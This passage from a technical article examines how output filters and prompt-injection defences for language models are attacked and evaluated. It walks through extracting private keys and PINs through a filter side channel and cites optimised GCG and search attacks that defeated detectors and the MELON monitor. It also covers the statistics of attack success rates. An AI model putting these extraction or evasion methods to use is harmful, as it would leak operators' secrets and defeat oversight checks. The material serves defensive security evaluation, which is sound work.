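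The researchers simulated a filter that, like MemFree, blocks any output containing a run of 20 tokens found in the training data. They added 1,000 private keys to the filter's record but didn't train the models on them. Private keys are long, random-looking strings that prove a user's identity to another computer, and are stored in files that begin with a standard header.

1. The attacker starts with the header, which is public.
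2. For each token that might come next, the attacker builds a repeated pattern and checks whether the model completes it.
3. If the model fails to write a token, that token is probably the next part of a key.
4. The attacker adds it to the known text and returns to step 2. If a wrong token has slipped in, no continuation will trigger the filter, and the attacker goes back to try another.

The test in step 2 was right more than 99.9% of the time. With over 10,000 possible next tokens, it can still produce several false candidates each time, so the attacker tried common tokens first. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys on all three sizes of GPT-Neo, using between 338,000 and 376,000 queries on average. The models had never encountered the keys, so the information came entirely from the filter.

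The researchers also used this side channel on GitHub Copilot, whose filter hides suggestions that match public code. They took dated changes to a popular project and checked which ones Copilot would write with the filter on. It could write all the changes they tested from after October 2021, which suggests that GitHub had last collected training data around then.

Whether guessing is practical depends on the secret and on how the filter matches it. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If the model can print long lists accurately, an attacker can ask for half of these values, see whether the filter blocks the answer, and keep halving the remaining group until the PIN is found, which takes at most fourteen answers. For the sixteen-character key, a filter that looks only for the complete value reveals almost nothing, because nobody can try $5\times10^{28}$ strings.

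But an operator may want the filter to block fragments too, because an attacker could otherwise extract the key in pieces. Suppose it blocks any four consecutive characters of the key. There are about 14.8 million possible runs of four letters and digits, so an attacker who tests 1,000 per answer could try them all in about 15,000 answers. After finding one run, the attacker can keep its last three characters and try all 62 possibilities for the next. Fewer than a thousand further guesses would reveal the rest. Matching only the complete key resists this guessing, but it lets fragments through.

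Some teams at SaTML checked a suspected secret by having the chatbot repeat it, without using any of their ten scored guesses. Some filters replaced individual characters of the secret wherever they appeared, so attackers asked simple questions, such as which letter follows "a", and worked out the secret's characters from the replacements.

An operator can make guessing harder by adding decoys to the filter's list, so that a blocked answer no longer proves a guess was right. Limiting blocked answers per user doesn't limit wrong guesses, which pass through the filter normally, so the operator has to notice the long series of guesses instead. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, which looks for suspicious patterns in incoming queries. Against two automated attacks, including PLeak, it reduced exact recovery of system prompts from 0.73–0.95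 to at most 0.01. Those attacks tried to make the model repeat its instructions, so the result doesn't show how well AdvGuard would detect someone testing guesses.

### Keeping the secret out of the model's input

An operator can avoid most of these problems by never giving the model the secret. Deep and colleagues recommend this despite their favourable result for filtering. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's 2026 edition similarly advises developers to assume that users could discover hidden instructions, and not to store passwords or access keys in them.

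A chatbot that looks up orders doesn't need the database key in its system prompt. The model can write a request such as "look up order 4471", and ordinary software can add the key, query the database and return only the result. No prompt can make the model reveal a key it has never received, whether in plain text or encoded. The software must also remove the key from error messages and logs before the model reads them.

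Keeping a key secret doesn't protect everything the key gives access to. An attacker who can't learn the key may still get the model to request another customer's order. The software that handles the request therefore has to check what each user is allowed to see, without relying on the model to identify the user.

Some agents need to hold a secret and also read text from strangers. Rahman and Kim tested a design that divides the work of handling a web page between two uses of the same model. A planner chooses the agent's actions and may hold the secret, but never receives the page. A reader summarises the page but never receives the secret. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 80 disguised requests or 30 requests for an encoded secret caused a leak, and the agent still completed nine of ten ordinary tasks. These tasks were easy to divide because the planner didn't need anything from the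 page to choose its next action.

If an agent needs to contact only a few sites, the operator can also block requests to all others. This works however the secret is encoded, because the block depends only on the site's address. It doesn't help when the attacker is the user, since the answer has to reach that user.

Instructions are harder to remove from a system prompt than keys, because the model needs them to perform its task. An operator can keep passwords out of the prompt but has to accept that users may learn the rest. A secret word that users must supply, such as "penguin", never has to reach the model. Software can check the user's entry and pass the model only the result. This check confirms correct guesses just as a filter does, so it needs a limit on attempts, as login pages have.

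## Testing an output filter against optimised attacks

If some successful attacks don't produce the blocked phrase, its absence from an answer doesn't show that the attack failed. An operator can check for such attacks by recording whether each answer contains the phrase and whether an attacker could recover the protected content from it.

### A hundred attempts

Suppose an attacker runs GCG on a chatbot that guards the secret word "penguin", using "Sure, here is" as the target string, and sends 100 of the resulting prompts to the chatbot without a filter. The numbers are invented:

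| | Secret recoverable | Secret not recoverable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contains "Sure, here is" | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Answer doesn't contain it | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The operator then adds a string filter that discards every finished answer containing the phrase. The attack success rate depends on the rule for counting a success:

| An attempt succeeds if | Filter off | Filter on |
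|---|---|---|
| The answer contains the phrase | 60% | 0% |
| The answer contains the phrase and the secret is recoverable | 20% | 0% |
| The secret is recoverable | 30% | 10% |

The first rule doubles the attack's apparent success rate, because 40 of the 60 answers with the phrase continue with a joke, a refusal or something else useless. Both rules give a success rate of 0% against any filter that removes the phrase, even though the second seems stricter. In fact, this filter stops two thirds of the successful attempts, and one attempt in ten still succeeds.

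The attacker optimised these prompts without the filter. If the attacker searches again with the filter on but still optimises for the opening "Sure, here is", the search finds nothing, and the filter looks even stronger. A search that rewards any answer revealing the word might find prompts that work 35 times in 100. That success rate would be higher than before the operator added the filter, because the search would no longer favour prompts that produce only the opening.

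With a token ban, the operator has to run the attempts again and can't just remove the first row of the table. The model would write 60 different answers in place of the originals, and some of those might reveal the secret.

### When the filter changes the measurement

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of the chance that a given kind of attack meets a given criterion. The tester has to define both the kind of attack and the criterion first. A criterion can be precise but useless, and the paper's example is a rule that counts an answer as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

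Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The judge, whether a person, a rule or a model, counts a share TPR of the real successes as successes, and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as well. The measured rate is then, on average,

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In the example with the filter off, $\alpha$ is 0.3. The phrase rule counts 20 of the 30 real successes and 40 of the 70 failures as successes, so the measured rate is 0.6. With the filter on, TPR and FPR both drop to zero, so the measured rate is zero whatever $\alpha$ is.

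Chouldechova and colleagues warn that two systems can't be compared if the judge makes different errors on them. In one of their illustrations, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Using the phrase rule to compare a chatbot with and without the filter is an extreme case of this problem.

Even a better judge can distort low success rates. If the true rate is 1% and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but mislabels 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 5.85%, and most of the counted successes are actually failures. A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for $\alpha$. These error rates should come from hand-labelled answers of the filtered system, since answers that pass the filter may be harder or easier to judge than unfiltered ones.

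An automated search will also exploit a poor measure of success. The test that comes with StruQ, a method that trains models to resist prompt injection, counts an attack as successful if the model writes a fixed phrase such as "Hacked". Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model against StruQ, and the attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. These attacks scored highly but gave little evidence about the defence. An output filter for "Hacked" would reduce that score to zero without making the model any better at ignoring planted instructions.

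The number of tries matters as much as the judge. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

so the 10% that remained in the example becomes 65% after ten tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found an earlier comparison that reported 89% for one attack and 31% for GCG, but the first figure allowed 392 answers per request and the second allowed one. With 392 answers, a request that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 98% of cases.

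In one study, researchers sent Llama-2-7B-Chat plain harmful requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in another study reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. A filter test that gives optimised prompts 50 tries should give plain requests the same number.

### What zero successes can prove

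If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of no success in $N$ independent tries is $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, then, zero successes in 100 tries means a rate below about 3%, and zero in 15,000 means a rate below 0.02%.

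The second figure, 0.02%, applies to the test in which Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on systems with an output filter. This leaves aside that their leak score searched for much the same strings as the filter. A rate of 0.02% is low for a single message, but at that rate a campaign of 5,000 attacks, the size they used, would succeed 63% of the time. Treating each campaign as a single trial gives the same number, because zero successes in three campaigns is compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. Those three campaigns tested the filter on its own, and adding the three that combined it with other defences lowers the limit to 39%.

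Counting campaigns is also fairer because the attacks within a campaign are not independent. The attacking model rewrites its earlier attempts, so if it settles on a poor approach, thousands of failures may come from the same mistake. Attacks can also become more successful in later rounds. Against the repeated security rules, the leak rate rose from 0.4% over the first 25 rounds to 3.8% over 277. Deep and colleagues warn against tests shorter than 50 to 100 rounds, but their own results show that even 100 rounds would have missed the serious leaks from two of the defences.

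The $3/N$ limit also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Testing a filter with fifteen thousand plain-text requests for the word "penguin" does not show whether it would stop a request for the word backwards. Similarly, the five-word filter of Zhang and colleagues stopped every request for an exact copy but few of the adapted requests on the largest model they tried. A tester can make $3/N$ as small as desired by running more of the same attacks without learning whether a different kind would succeed.

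### Early adaptive attacks on text defences

In the 2023 paper *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to adapt GCG to several defences, none of which checked the model's answers. One was a perplexity filter, which rejects a prompt if its text is too unpredictable. It caught at least 99% of ordinary GCG prompts on each of the five models tested.

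An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that is both effective and readable, by minimising

$$(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

where the first loss measures how unlikely the target string is, the second measures the perplexity of the prompt, and $w$ sets the balance. At $w=0.1$ almost every prompt passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed a version that checked ten tokens at a time. At higher weights the attack worked no better than plain requests. The search couldn't satisfy both terms.

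Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52% and increased the share that passed the ten-token filter from 17% to 32%. The two versions of the filter also rejected about 6% and 9% of ordinary prompts, which Jain and colleagues considered too many to discard outright.

A second defence used another model to paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the target model. This reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for requests without the attack. With access to the paraphrasing model's weights, the researchers found a prompt that made that model reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly. They demonstrated this on only one string, so the result doesn't show how often the attack would work.

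Jain and colleagues concluded that filters might be stronger for text than for images, where attacks quickly overcame similar defences. They left open whether this difference would last or only reflected weak search algorithms at the time, and an experiment with one algorithm can't settle which. The two losses conflicted because GCG produces garbled suffixes. A search in which a language model writes the prompts starts with fluent text, so it should rarely face that conflict.

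### Twelve defences in 2025

Searches for adversarial prompts worked well by October 2025, when *The Attacker Moves Second* appeared. In that paper, Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, which all repeat the same loop: propose a prompt, score the result, keep the best candidates and update the method.

- The gradient attack was GCG. They used it against only one defence.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed a prompt, received the target's answer and a score, and tried again up to five times. Training then adjusted the attacking model's weights.
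- In the search attack, a language model rewrote the best earlier prompts, with a limit of 800 queries to the target.
- More than 500 people attacked the defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks. For defences tested on several models, the figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the table names another model.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success |
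|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks (a Llama 3.3 variant) | Search | 96% |
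| Protect AI | Detector | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detector | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a second model from repeating a hidden key | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model (Llama 3.3) | Search | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the design |

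Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates above 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor. The attack search used each detector's verdict and confidence score as feedback.

None of the twelve defences is a token ban or a string filter on the model's answers. A detector can check either prompts or answers, but in these tests the four detectors checked text that the attacker had planted in the material an agent reads, so they were input filters. MELON is the closest to an output filter, because it checks the model's actions. It runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise the material, and raises an alarm if the model repeats any of its actions from the first run. The search defeated MELON with text containing an instruction to ignore the planted instructions when summarising.

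The results are therefore strong evidence against trusting static tests, and good evidence that attackers can fool trained detectors. They don't measure how often an optimised prompt would get a secret past a string filter. However, the search produced prompts that used base64, hexadecimal, misspellings and other languages without any hint from the researchers. A search that scores recoverable content could plausibly find prompts that request the same disguises in the answer.

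### Are such attackers realistic?

Defenders can object that few real attackers have a training cluster, the detector's scores and hundreds of helpers. Jain and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2023. They proposed limiting how many model evaluations the attacker can use and assuming that the weights of the model and its filters are secret, as they are for commercial chatbots. Someone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusal training directly and has little need for an adversarial prompt. Jain and colleagues also cite Apple's Face ID as a real product protected by secrecy.

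Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of rented graphics processors doesn't provide real security.

The measurements weaken the objection about budget, at least for the search attack. The table lists results for the four detectors with Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. The static attack is a standard template. The last column covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

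| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

Anyone can send 46 messages, but an outsider wouldn't normally receive a detector's confidence score, so the objection about access is stronger. Telling the attacking model how the MELON defence worked raised its success rate from 76% to 95%, which suggests how much inside knowledge can help. But the human contestants didn't know which defences they faced, or whether there were any, and at least one of them succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios. The best single contestant to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%,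 so part of the humans' advantage came from having many contestants.

An operator who watches for repeated blocks can also suspend an account long before its 46th attempt, which none of these figures take into account. The objection is therefore reasonable for a monitored service with a secret filter, but weak for a filter that has to work on its own. A tester can let readers judge whether the objection applies by reporting what the attacker knew and how many attempts it made.

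The table also shows why a test needs the unfiltered system for comparison. PIGuard was the most resistant detector, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini even without a detector, so any filter would have looked perfect against it. The search succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-5 Mini, both without a detector and with PromptGuard.

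### A protocol for output filters

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for monitors that apply fixed rules to an agent's actions. The attacker knows the rules and optimises strings against the monitor itself. The tester reports how useful the agent remains and how much the monitor slows it down. According to the paper, nobody yet knows whether such monitors withstand a strong optimised attack. A test of an output filter can follow the same principles. For the chatbot with a secret word, it could work like this:

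1. Define the harm: someone who doesn't know the secret word learns it. For each campaign, draw a new word at random from a list of 1,000, so that a blind guess succeeds only 0.1% of the time.
2. Run the search on the complete system with the filter on. In one version, give the attacker only what a user would receive. In another, reveal the filter's rules.
3. Let the attacker choose any target string and any way of writing the secret, and change both during the search.
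4. At the end of the campaign, have the attacker name the word. Count a success only if it is correct.
5. Repeat everything with the filter off and the same budget, and again with plain requests in place of optimised ones.
6. Report the number of campaigns, the queries and computing time in each, and the share of ordinary answers that the filter blocked.

If $F$ stands for the filter, $s$ for the secret and $d$ for the attacker's method of decoding, the search looks for

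$$\max_{x,\,d}\;\Pr\big[d(F(y))=s\big],\qquad y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)$$

For a token ban, the model's probabilities $p$ already include the ban, and $F$ changes nothing. The probability is taken over random secrets as well as random answers, so a decoder has no advantage if it always returns "penguin".

Nasr and colleagues found that a search becomes random guessing when its only feedback is success or failure, so they gave their attacker the target's answers and a rating from 1 to 10 by another model. For the secret word, the search could receive partial credit for each correct letter. If this credit is easy to exploit, the attacker wastes effort, but the final result remains valid because it depends only on the word the attacker names.

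Harmful advice has no such exact test. People have to read a sample of the answers, preferably without knowing whether the filter was on, and the tester should report the automatic judge's errors separately for each system and attack. The requests need checking as well, because a filter hasn't failed if it lets through a harmless answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests that included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They also found that answering only one of ten requests about politics would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

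When several defences work together, many attacks never reach the output filter. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) therefore tests its output check separately, on jailbreak prompts that got past the input check and drew unsafe answers. This isolates the output check's contribution, but the sample depends on the input check. An attacker who adapts to both checks may reach the output filter with prompts unlike those in the sample.

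### Counting false blocks

A filter that blocks every answer passes any security test, so the false-block rate should be reported with the attack success rate. The false-block rate varies greatly with the harmless examples in the test. PromptGuard flagged 0.6% of GuardrailAgent's harmless prompts but all of the harmless prompts in the comparison by Xin and colleagues. The two studies may have used different versions or settings, but an operator couldn't rely on either number without trying the filter on their own traffic.

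False-block rates also depend on what counts as a false block. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested two models as guardrails that decide at each step whether an AI agent may continue. The attacks came through skill files, which the agent reads along with its task. In two groups of attacks, GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% and 12% of the successful attacks and blocked 42% and 40% of the runs in which the attack had failed. Sonnet 5 missed 36% and 44% of the successful attacks and blocked 26% and 14% of the runs with failed ones. *SkillHarm* counts blocked runs with failed attacks as false positives, but many operators would be happy to stop any run that contains an attempted attack. The figures therefore probably overstate how often these guardrails would wrongly block ordinary users, who mostly aren't under attack.

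For a classifier, the tester also has to fix the blocking threshold before the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, reports how many attacks each detector catches when it flags 1% of harmless texts. The thresholds were chosen on the same harmless texts used in the evaluation, which the paper acknowledges favours the detectors. An operator has to choose the threshold on past traffic and then measure false blocks on new traffic, where the false-block rate may no longer be 1%.
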